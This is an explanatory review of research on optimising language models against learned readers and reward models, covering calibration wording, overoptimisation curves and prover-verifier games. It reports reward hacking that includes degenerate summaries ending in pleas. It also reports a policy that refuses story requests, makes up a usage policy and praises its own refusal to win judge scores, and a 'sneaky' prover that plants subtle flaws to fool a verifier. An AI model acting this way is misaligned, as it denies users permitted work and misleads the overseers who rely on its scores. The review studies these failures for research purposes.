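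The remaining error on BioASQ is large enough to matter in practice. If nearly all of it is overconfidence, readers would be about 73% sure, on average, of answers that are right 39% of the time, which would badly serve the doctor in the paper's running example. The surrogate is probably not the cause, since a paragraph can state 75% so clearly that every reader copies it correctly, and the 75% can still be inaccurate. Training on trivia calibrated the policy's confidence on trivia, and some of that calibration did not carry over to molecular biology.

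In the biography test, Claude split each biography into separate claims, dropped the subjective ones, assigned a confidence to each remaining claim and checked the claim against Wikipedia. The final model's claims were right 46.8% of the time, compared with 39.9% for the factuality baseline and 44.5% for the starting policy. The starting policy's score surprised Band and colleagues, who attributed it to the policy's tendency to make less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

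The sample paragraphs fit that explanation. A biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne includes the phrase "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland" but states with certainty that he had a profound impact on Formula 1. The reward does little to discourage this, because it depends on the reader's forecast for one hidden question per paragraph. A vague, confident closing sentence doesn't lower the reward if it leaves that forecast unchanged.

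### What the crowdworkers did

Each crowdworker received a question, the true answer and a paragraph. They reported the probability of the answer that the paragraph favoured most, and whether that answer was right. Showing people the true answer made marking simple, but it also meant they were not forecasting in the usual sense. Someone who knows that the answer is *Treasure Island* may assign it a slightly higher probability when the paragraph calls it "most likely". It would have been safer to ask people for their answer and confidence first, and mark the answer afterwards.

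Band and colleagues also told the crowdworkers to read literally and ignore what they knew, because they were interested in users who rely heavily on the model. One of the final model's paragraphs shows how much a reader's own knowledge can change the forecast. The question is what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, besides inventing the muffler for cars. The paragraph gives a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. A literal reader puts 50% on the Maxim gun. A reader who knows that the Maxim gun was a machine gun adds the two probabilities and puts 75% on the same wrong answer. Another reader may notice that a silencer is a muffler for a gun and give the right answer with confidence.

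*KnowledgeGain* (2026), a paper on science news, describes a test closer to ordinary reading. Readers answer questions from what they already know, read an article, and answer again without looking back at it. The change in their answers measures what the article taught them, and "I don't know" counts separately from a wrong belief. A paragraph full of percentages could help readers who have it in front of them but be much less useful when they have to remember it.

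The crowdworkers were also an unusual group. Band and colleagues first gave 117 people one question with three paragraphs. The 32 who gave the expected responses took a test lasting about an hour, and the best 15 went on to the main task. All the screening examples were unambiguous, and the examples in the instructions used numerical confidences. These choices sensibly avoided teaching people a particular meaning for words like "likely", but they also selected people who are good at extracting numbers from text. The main task did include ambiguous paragraphs, since its questions were a random sample.

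Five of the 15 people were then excluded from the results because their agreement with Claude had fallen below 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. These five had made no mistakes in the hour-long test, so they had probably become careless rather than found a different but reasonable way to read. Still, agreement with Claude was a poor test of carelessness, because the surrogate had learned from Claude, and removing the people who disagree most with Claude will tend to make human results look like Claude's. Questions with known answers, scattered through the main task, would have caught careless workers just as well. Reporting the ECE for all 15 people would also have shown whether the exclusions affected the result.

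People and Claude often disagreed, even after the removals. Their confidence ratings for the final model's paragraphs correlated at 0.626, so one set of ratings accounts for only about 39% of the variation in the other. They also disagreed about whether the top answer was right on about one in eight of those paragraphs, based on a kappa of 0.739 and these accuracies. Some of that disagreement may explain why people marked fewer answers right than Claude did for all three models.

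During reinforcement learning, agreement between pairs of crowdworkers rose from 0.719 to 0.886, but agreement between people and Claude rose only from 0.618 to 0.626. Clearer wording should have raised both, so the second result is evidence against the previous section's suggestion that training made the wording clearer. The rise for pairs of crowdworkers was measured on few paragraphs and could be partly chance.

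People and Claude had similar ECEs, 0.116 and 0.108, even though they disagreed a lot about individual paragraphs. This is possible because ECE compares average confidence with average accuracy, so two readers can have similar scores without agreeing about any particular text. The human test is therefore reasonable evidence that training against the surrogate improved people's calibration overall, but much weaker evidence that the surrogate can predict how a person will respond to a given paragraph.

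### Comparisons that would isolate the surrogate

The paper doesn't report the surrogate's accuracy on paragraphs held out from its training, which is the most useful missing number. The download page for tatsu-lab's *linguistic calibration extract answers*, the half of the surrogate that lists candidate answers, doesn't report it either.

Training a copy of the policy directly against Claude, even for a short run, would also help. If that copy reached an ECE of 0.07, for example, the surrogate's errors would be adding substantially to the ECE, and a better surrogate would be worth building. If the copy also finished near 0.108, the limit would be the policy's ability to tell which of its own answers are wrong. A full run was expensive in 2024, but a comparison over a few dozen steps would have been affordable.

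Band and colleagues included one comparison that involves no reinforcement learning. For each test question, Claude merged eight drafts by the original Llama 2, as in summary distillation. On TriviaQA, with Claude as the reader, these merged paragraphs had an ECE of 0.112 and an accuracy of 63.7%, almost the same as the final model's 0.108 and 64.7%. Reinforcement learning therefore roughly recovered the calibration on TriviaQA that the policy had lost in learning to imitate the summaries. The final model takes far less computation to use, because it needs only one draft and no help from Claude. It was also better calibrated on the less familiar questions in SciQ, with an ECE of 0.213 against 0.295 for the merged paragraphs.

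Stronger models could get similar calibration from a prompt alone. GPT-4 with eight example summaries in its prompt had an ECE of 0.119 on 1,000 TriviaQA questions and answered 80.4% of them correctly. The surrogate's advantage was making a small open model about as well calibrated as GPT-4, though the small model still answered far fewer questions correctly.

No people read the merged paragraphs or GPT-4's. At $0.85 per reading, testing either set on the same 1,008 questions would have cost about $860. Without any new readings, Band and colleagues could compare people's ECE on paragraphs that state the answer's probability as a percentage with their ECE on paragraphs that use only words. They could also compute a Brier score for the top answer, which, unlike ECE, reflects how well people distinguish likely answers from unlikely ones. The logarithmic score of the whole forecast, which is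 the measure that training improved, can't be computed for people because they reported a probability only for the top answer.

### How people and models read confidence phrases

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, studied the ambiguous wording that Band and colleagues left to future work. They showed 94 people in the United States sentences in which a named speaker believes something is "likely", "doubtful" or "almost certain", using 14 such expressions in all. Participants estimated the probability the speaker had in mind, in steps of five percentage points. Nobody could check the statements, such as whether someone's boss has two pets, so that participants' own knowledge would not interfere. Ten language models did the same task.

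People agreed on the order of the expressions but much less on the numbers. On average, one person's reading of an expression differed from the group's mean by 8.9 points. Always guessing the most common response to each expression would match a randomly chosen person only 27.6% of the time.

The best models came closer to the group than most individuals did. On average, Gemini's readings were 4.1 points from the group's mean, and GPT-4's were 4.6. Seven of the ten models matched the popular responses significantly better than individual people did. Small models could be much worse. The average error was 12.0 points for Llama 3 8B and 21.4 for OLMo 7B, compared with 25 for random answers. A surrogate reader is usually a small model, so it probably needs training on good readings before we can trust how it interprets words. The models' responses also varied less than people's, so a simulated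 reader is a better guide to the average person than to the range of people.

Belem and colleagues then repeated the experiment with statements about facts a reader might know. Half the statements were true and half were false. The task was still to report the speaker's belief. The six best models rated the same expression 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false. For the word "possible", the difference reached 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller effect.

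This bias is a problem for a forecast-based reward because it makes vague wording look more informative than it is. Suppose an answer is right 70% of the time and the policy calls it "probable". A reader with no relevant knowledge takes that as 0.70 and scores −0.611 on average. If the simulated reader's own knowledge affects its forecast, it might read the word as 0.735 when the answer is right and 0.665 when it is wrong, a gap of 7 points. Its average score is then 0.7 ln 0.735 + 0.3 ln 0.335, or −0.544. The policy gains 0.067 by using a word that leaves room for the simulated reader's knowledge, with no benefit to people who don't know the answer. A clear "70%" would leave less room for that knowledge to affect the forecast.

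Band and colleagues told Claude to ignore its knowledge of the answer, but the ten models in the experiment had similar instructions and still showed the bias. Claude was not among them, so the size of its bias is unknown. One way to measure it would be to replace the right answer in a paragraph with a wrong one, keep the rest of the wording the same, and see whether Claude's probability changes.

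Yeh and colleagues used models in place of human readers in a system that rewrites a model's answers to convey the right level of confidence. The system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using past accuracy, and looks up hedging phrases that convey the corrected level. Another model then works those phrases into the answer. The readers are three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and each rates every answer three times.

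The three models' ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.85, which is encouraging but probably overstates the agreement. The models' prompt included human ratings of common hedging phrases from the same earlier work as the benchmark for the comparison. Correlation also misses errors that all phrases share. It could be perfect even if people read every phrase as 15 points stronger than the models do.

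Yeh and colleagues' rewriting reduced calibration error by up to 58%, but they measured that error with the same three models that had guided the rewriting. No people read the rewritten answers. Band and colleagues, by contrast, trained against one simulated reader and then checked the result with real readers.

Better evidence about people comes from research led by Mark Steyvers at the University of California, Irvine. UC Irvine (2025) reported that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested explanations whose style depended on the model's confidence in its answer. With these explanations, people's confidence came closer to the model's accuracy for all three models in the study, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their calibration was generally still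 worse than the model's own. So wording can help people judge an answer without any surrogate, but readers still miss some of the information the model has about its own reliability.

### The cost of a misread phrase

Suppose the policy writes "I am fairly confident" about answers that are right 70% of the time. The surrogate reads the phrase as a probability of 0.70. The surrogate's average score is again −0.611, the best possible for such answers, so training does not push the policy to change the wording.

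If people read the same phrase as 0.85, they are 15 points overconfident. Their average score is 0.7 ln 0.85 + 0.3 ln 0.15, or −0.683, which is 0.072 lower than if they had read it correctly. A reader left at 0.5 would score −0.693, so reading the phrase correctly improves the score by 0.082, and the misreading loses nearly nine tenths of that improvement.

Misreading the phrase can also change decisions. In the earlier case, a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstaining loses 0.25, so a reader should answer only when confidence is above 0.75. A reader who interprets the phrase correctly abstains and loses 0.25, while one who reads it as 0.85 answers, expecting to lose 0.15, and loses 0.30 on average.

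Smaller misreadings matter much less, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. If people read the phrase as 0.75, the loss is only 0.006. Differences between individuals also add less loss than a large error that everyone shares. If half of the readers take the phrase as 0.61 and half as 0.79, the average loss is 0.020. Each reader is then 9 points from the truth, about the typical distance that Belem and colleagues found. The best models in that experiment were within about 5 points of the human average, so a good simulated reader should be safe for most phrases, but there is a danger in particular phrases or contexts where it is far off.

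The human test makes it unlikely that people consistently read the final model's paragraphs very differently from how Claude did. If they had read all of them as 15 points stronger than Claude did, their ECE would almost certainly have been well above 0.116. But many of the paragraphs state percentages, so a serious misreading of a few phrases could easily have little effect on the average.

Developers can look for such phrases by asking people to rate the ones the policy actually uses. They could then use these ratings in place of the simulated reader's probabilities in the surrogate's training data. This doesn't require many ratings, as Belem and colleagues needed only 2,632 to cover 14 expressions.

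Band and colleagues partly did this for the biography test by giving Claude a list of phrases with probabilities from an older study of people. The list included "possible" at 30%, "likely" at 75% and "almost certain" at 95%. However, the final model tends to use expressions that aren't on the list, such as "I believe" and "I am confident", so Claude had to extrapolate. The ECE for the biographies depends partly on how well Claude extrapolated.

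Correcting the surrogate would make the policy favor the accurate wording more than before, but the misread phrase could still be more common. Under the standard objective with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting policy's odds of one text over another by exp(reward difference / KL coefficient). With the coefficient of 0.1 that Band and colleagues used, a reward difference of 0.072 roughly doubles the odds of the accurate wording over the misread phrase. If the starting policy wrote the misread phrase nine times as often as the accurate one, it would still write it more than four times as often after ideal training.

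No phrase has one correct reading. Belem and colleagues point out that people's interpretations depend on who is speaking and how serious the event is, and that their participants were all in the United States. For example, "possible" may suggest one probability for a side effect and another for a delay. Ratings of bare phrases are a good start, but ratings of whole sentences on the subjects users ask about matter most.

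### Numbers in place of words

The obvious remedy is to have the policy state a probability, such as "70%". Any reader can copy the number, which leaves little room for misreading and makes the score depend less on what the reader already knows.

The reward alone is unlikely to teach this habit because, as explained in the previous section, a surrogate that copies a single reader can score a word and a number equally. Even a surrogate that reproduced the full variety of human readings would score the number only about 0.020 higher in the example above, which would multiply the number's odds by only 1.2 at the same KL coefficient. Developers who want numbers should put them in the examples the policy learns from before reinforcement learning, or ask for them in the prompt.

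Numbers also have drawbacks. Belem and colleagues cite research showing that people generally prefer to express uncertainty in words, and Yeh and colleagues cite evidence that people find it hard to reason accurately with numerical probabilities. A reader may correctly report the "70%" in a paragraph and still act as though the answer were certain. The crowdworkers' task could not detect this, because they reported the paragraph's confidence, not their own. People tend to overestimate models' accuracy, so some users may trust any answer with a precise percentage more than they should.

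A percentage also must refer to a clear event. In the paragraph about Maxim, the numbers add up to 100%, but two of the three answers overlap, so a reader has to decide whether to combine them. The final model's paragraph about tanagers gives a 75% likelihood that the birds are brightly coloured, but ends by calling them certainly colourful. A reader asked about their colour could reasonably answer 75% or 100%. A paragraph with a dozen claims would be tiring to read if every claim had a number, but readers would have to guess about any claim without one.

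A sensible compromise is to state a number for the claims readers are most likely to act on and use words elsewhere. "Probably *Treasure Island* (about 75%)" is hardly longer than either version alone. To test whether this works better, researchers would need to let people use their own knowledge, hide the true answer, and ask what they themselves believe after reading.

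## Summaries optimised against a learned model of human preference

Band and colleagues tested people on paragraphs from before and after reinforcement learning, but not on paragraphs from a longer run. We therefore can't tell from their results whether more training against the surrogate would have helped readers further or begun to mislead them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had already run that kind of test at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with a surrogate that predicted people's preferences rather than their forecasts. They trained several policies against it, some lightly and some very hard, and asked people to judge the summaries.

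### Learning which summary people prefer

The policies summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (word fragments). About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary, which is close to what a surrogate reader measures. Their paid labellers first wrote down what they took each summary to mean, without seeing the post. They then chose the better of two summaries. The full dataset has 64,832 of these comparisons.

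The reward model began as a copy of the summarising model, with an extra output that gives each summary a score. If two summaries score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a labeller chooses the first is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training raises the log probability of the labellers' actual choices, much as Band and colleagues trained ForecastProbs on Claude's probabilities. Unlike a forecast-based reward, this one involves no true answer against which to correct the score when labellers like a misleading summary.

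People often disagree about summaries, which limits how well any surrogate can predict their choices. The table shows how often various judges chose the same summary as a labeller, where guessing would give 50%. Both summaries in each pair came from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model, before reinforcement learning in the first column and after it in the second. ROUGE is an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person.

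| Judge | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

Every agreement rate fell, probably in part because the trained policy's summaries were closer to one another in quality. The larger reward model, which had supplied the training reward, still agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did, though the rate between labellers has a standard error of nearly six points. The smaller reward model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

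With this amount of training, the gains carried over to human readers. Labellers preferred the smaller trained policy's summaries to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43%. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, which explains some of the difference, but labellers still preferred the larger trained policy's summaries about 65% of the time after adjusting for length.

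### Where prediction and preference parted

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise summaries against a reward model by training policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. They used an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. With a penalty coefficient of 0.10, the policy moved 3.8 nats from its starting model (nats are the units of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms). With a coefficient of 0.05, it moved 19.0 nats. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posts' authors had written.

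At first, training against the reward model produced summaries that people liked more. With further training, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and then less than they had liked earlier ones. By the end, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices.

One policy had moved 250 nats, compared with 14 and 18 for the final policies that people liked. Given a post about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The text still gives the rough gist of the post. All the published samples from this policy end with a plea such as "pls halp".

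A separate test suggests that the pleas came from a bias in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. The question doesn't belong there, yet a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summary higher about two times in three. Most posts in the training data come from forums where people do ask for advice, so a request for help was usually a sign of a faithful summary. The larger reward model made the same mistake only about a quarter of the time.

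Stiennon and colleagues added comparisons to the training data for their final reward models, including 8,293 between summaries from two policies that they had optimised against an earlier reward model. Band and colleagues did not refit in this way.

### A large model in the labellers' place

Tracing such a curve precisely takes a great many human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a six-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. Finally, they optimised a policy to maximise the proxy's score and tracked its gold score.

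No person judged any of the results. The gold model corresponds to Claude in the work of Band and colleagues, and the proxy corresponds to the surrogate reader, so the curves show only the gap between a surrogate and the larger model it imitates.

Gao and colleagues optimised either with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates n candidate texts and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. Selection doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it changes which texts come out, and a short calculation gives the size of that change.

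Let u be the share of the policy's texts that score lower than a given text. For a single random text, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, high values are more common, with density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The factor n contributes ln n. The average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, so the remaining factor, uⁿ⁻¹, contributes −(n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 8 therefore moves the output by 1.2 nats, the best of 512 by 5.2, and the best of 60,000 by only 10.0.

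The calculation assumes that no two candidates tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that in general the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. For instance, a policy that writes the same sentence every time has a true divergence of zero, however many candidates it generates.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold score:

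- best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the starting policy scores 0 and one unit is a standard deviation. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. Each method has its own fitted α and β, which depend on the proxy's size and training data.

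With the made-up values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the slope of the curve for best-of-n selection is α − 2βd, or 0.8 − 0.4d, which reaches zero at d = 2. The curve therefore peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, which by the formula above means choosing from about 147 candidates.

| Candidates | KL (nats) | d | Gain, αd | Loss, βd² | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
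| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.94 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 2.53 | 2.00 | 0.53 |

Eight candidates give four fifths of the best possible gain, and 60,000 would give less than eight do.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. It peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

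Reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than selection does, both to improve a policy and to make it worse, so a distance that is safe for one method cannot be used as a limit for the other. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar in human evaluations. People judged summaries from the two methods about equally good at the same average reward, even though reinforcement learning had moved the policy further.

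### Why the curve turns over

One of the test questions was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 candidates, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. A larger pool contains more good answers but also more bad answers that the proxy overrates, and selection picks the highest proxy score whether or not the answer is good.

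Random error alone would not make the curve fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with mean zero. Among texts with a given proxy score, the average gold score is then the proxy score times V/(V + W), where V is the variance of the gold score and W is the variance of the noise. If W is a third of V, each point gained on the proxy raises the gold score by 0.75 of a point on average, so harder optimisation still improves the summaries.

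Quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as optimisation proceeds. Gao and colleagues think this happens because the proxy is trained on ordinary texts and then has to score unusual ones. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length long after extra words have stopped helping. Best-of-n selection has the same problem, even though it doesn't change the policy. The 90,000 training comparisons contain 180,000 answers, so a kind of answer that occurs once in 60,000 would appear about three times.

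Of 30,000 candidate answers to the riddle, the proxy ranked a pothole first. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, above the sponge, but most people would disagree with that ranking. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this second source of error, the difference between the gold labels and what people want.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies reached higher peaks and had a smaller β. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than guessing, and training on the same comparisons several times did not make up for the shortage. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it only to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 lowered it to 0.655.

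A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. This is mildly reassuring, although *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the finding rests on only two policy sizes. Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

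In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a simple formula for the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. They prove, for a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They then tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact shape of the curve is somewhat uncertain.

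This is rather discouraging, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. Ten times as many comparisons justify moving the policy just 2.3 nats further.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of texts does not reliably predict how well it will train a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to judge pairs of stories, some by answering at once and some by reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on stories written by people. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak rating, on a scale like the one used for chess players. With a reasoning judge of four billion parameters, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the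 end of training. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the gap. Larger judges generally trained better policies.

### What a KL penalty prevents

Stiennon and colleagues point out that a KL penalty keeps the policy's writing varied, as well as close to texts like those the reward model has seen. Gao and colleagues tried penalties of different sizes and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty did not raise the peak score. It made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, much as ending the training early would have done. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

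A penalty can therefore keep a policy from going far past the peak, but only if the developer has another way to know where the peak is. It also doesn't rule out mistakes close to the starting point. In the earlier example, an overrated phrasing appeared in 1% of the starting policy's texts. Putting it into every text would require a KL divergence of only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, if nothing else changed. The final policies of Stiennon and colleagues moved three to four times as far and were still good, so a limit strict enough to prevent every such mistake would also have prevented much of the improvement.

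In one case reported in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training was already suppressing reward hacking. A strong penalty pulled the policy back towards its starting behaviour, which undid the suppression and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that reward hacking still occurs under KL penalties. It proposes training the reward model to give low scores to the policy's own texts, so that doubtful cases count against the policy.

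Some developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, drops it because such models can move far from the initial model during training. But DAPO also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, and no such rule exists for checking what a person will understand from a paragraph.

Gao and colleagues also estimated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, and refitting the reward model on new labels for each, would add βd ln k to the final gold score. With β = 0.25 and d = 4, two rounds would add 0.69 and four rounds 1.39, so each extra round adds less than the one before. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

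### Stronger judges and real people

A more capable surrogate can make over-optimisation harder to see. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. With judges that scored texts without reasoning, the training reward rose while the gold score fell, as is familiar from over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty did not improve performance. Judges that reasoned first led to policies with very high gold scores, but when the researchers read the texts, they found that the scores were misleading.

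One policy, trained from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy prohibiting it, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. The gold judge rated these responses highly. They also did well on a popular benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where the policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. A person who had asked for a story would have noticed the problem immediately. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might not hold once policies could manipulate a reward model, though they thought their own models were too weak to do so.

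Liu and colleagues found reasoning judges better at raising the gold score, while Raychev and colleagues usually found them worse. The difference may come from how the judges were trained. Liu and colleagues had their judges imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and found this step essential, whereas Raychev and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts. In both projects, a judge's agreement on fixed texts poorly predicted what happened when a policy trained against it.

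Neither project had people evaluate the trained policies, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used GPT-4o instead of human judges for its most realistic test, on the grounds that people are expensive and too slow to keep up with a training run. Given Liu and colleagues' result, high scores from another model are weak evidence that a remedy works for people.

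*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) did have people compare a policy's answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. The majority of human judges favoured the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, with the rest tied. A majority of four model judges favoured the trained policy in 63.3% and the original in 13.3%. People declared more ties, but when they had a preference, they favoured the trained policy about as consistently as the models did. The test was small, and the human judges were not experts. It also covered only one finished policy, so it can't show whether training stopped before or after the peak in human preference, as the series of policies that Stiennon and colleagues tested with their labellers could.

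## Mathematical solutions written for a small trained verifier

Unlike a summary, a school mathematics problem has a single right answer, so developers can reward a solution both for being correct and for being easy to check, whereas Stiennon and colleagues could only measure whether people liked a summary. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI rewarded both qualities, using a small language model, the verifier, in place of the person who checks the work. The verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution and gives the solution a score, which should be higher for correct solutions.

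The verifier learns from whether solutions are correct and, unlike the surrogate of Band and colleagues, is retrained in every round. Its training uses no judgements from human or simulated readers, so text written for it was not guaranteed to suit people.

### Correct answers that are hard to check

The simplest way to train a model on such problems is to reward only correct final answers. When Kirchner and colleagues did this, accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem, and became largely unintelligible late in training. People with 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily optimised solutions as on less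 optimised ones.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports a similar effect, with a language model judging legibility. Training a model only for correctness lowered the legibility of its reasoning by 2.1 points, but legibility stayed high when training rewarded reasoning that other models could follow.

### One round of the game

The prover is the model that writes the solutions. It and the verifier both belong to the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier's initial training (pretraining) used only about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. Both had also received light training on human-written mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues used half the training problems for the verifier and the other half for the prover.

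Each round begins with training the verifier. The starting prover writes many solutions to each problem, and the researchers select equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. The verifier then learns to score the correct ones higher, using the same kind of loss that Stiennon and colleagues used to train a model to predict which summary people prefer.

The prover trains next, as a single model with two roles. In the helpful role, it gets the most reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it is prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and it gets the most reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

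To calculate the reward, Kirchner and colleagues compare each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If a solution scores above the average, its reward is the difference between the two if it fits the role, and the negative of that difference if it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1. The table shows a made-up batch with an average score of 1.5.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Lead over average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
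|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover is penalised more for the unconvincing correct solution than for the mildly convincing incorrect one. A reward that always put correctness first worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues think it made the two roles write so differently that the verifier could tell them apart by style, without checking the mathematics. A tiny classifier could distinguish the roles throughout training under that reward, but its accuracy was close to chance by the last round under the reward in the table.

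The round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The researchers then add solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data, reset the models and start a new round. The verifier now trains on incorrect solutions that fooled it before, so the sneaky prover has to find new tricks.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is sound and the pair is complete. The verifier is sound if it rejects every incorrect solution, and the pair is complete if the helpful prover always writes a correct solution that the verifier accepts. In this equilibrium, the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can in each role. If the verifier would accept some incorrect solution, the sneaky prover would gain by writing it, and the verifier could do better with a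 strategy that avoids the error. The proof assumes that a prover can produce any text at all. Real training searches only some of the possibilities, so it protects the verifier only against tricks like those it finds.

### The test with people

In the main human experiment, 75 paid contractors judged solutions to grade-school problems from a test set. The solutions came from the starting model, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from the correctness-only model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. Contractors had 45 seconds to mark each solution as correct or incorrect, without a calculator or scratch paper. About half the solutions they saw were correct. Each contractor worked for at most four hours and was not told whether their judgements were right. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

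The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but were less accurate on the correctness-only model's solutions. On the helpful prover's solutions, their accuracy rose over successive rounds and they needed less time. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and far more of them had correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues chart the accuracy at each stage but don't state the percentages.

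So the game preserved legibility but didn't raise it above its starting level. Accuracy rose over the rounds but ended where it had been with the starting model, so the first round seems to have made solutions harder to check before later rounds reversed the effect. The researchers assigned solutions to contractors at random, so practice probably doesn't explain the rise.

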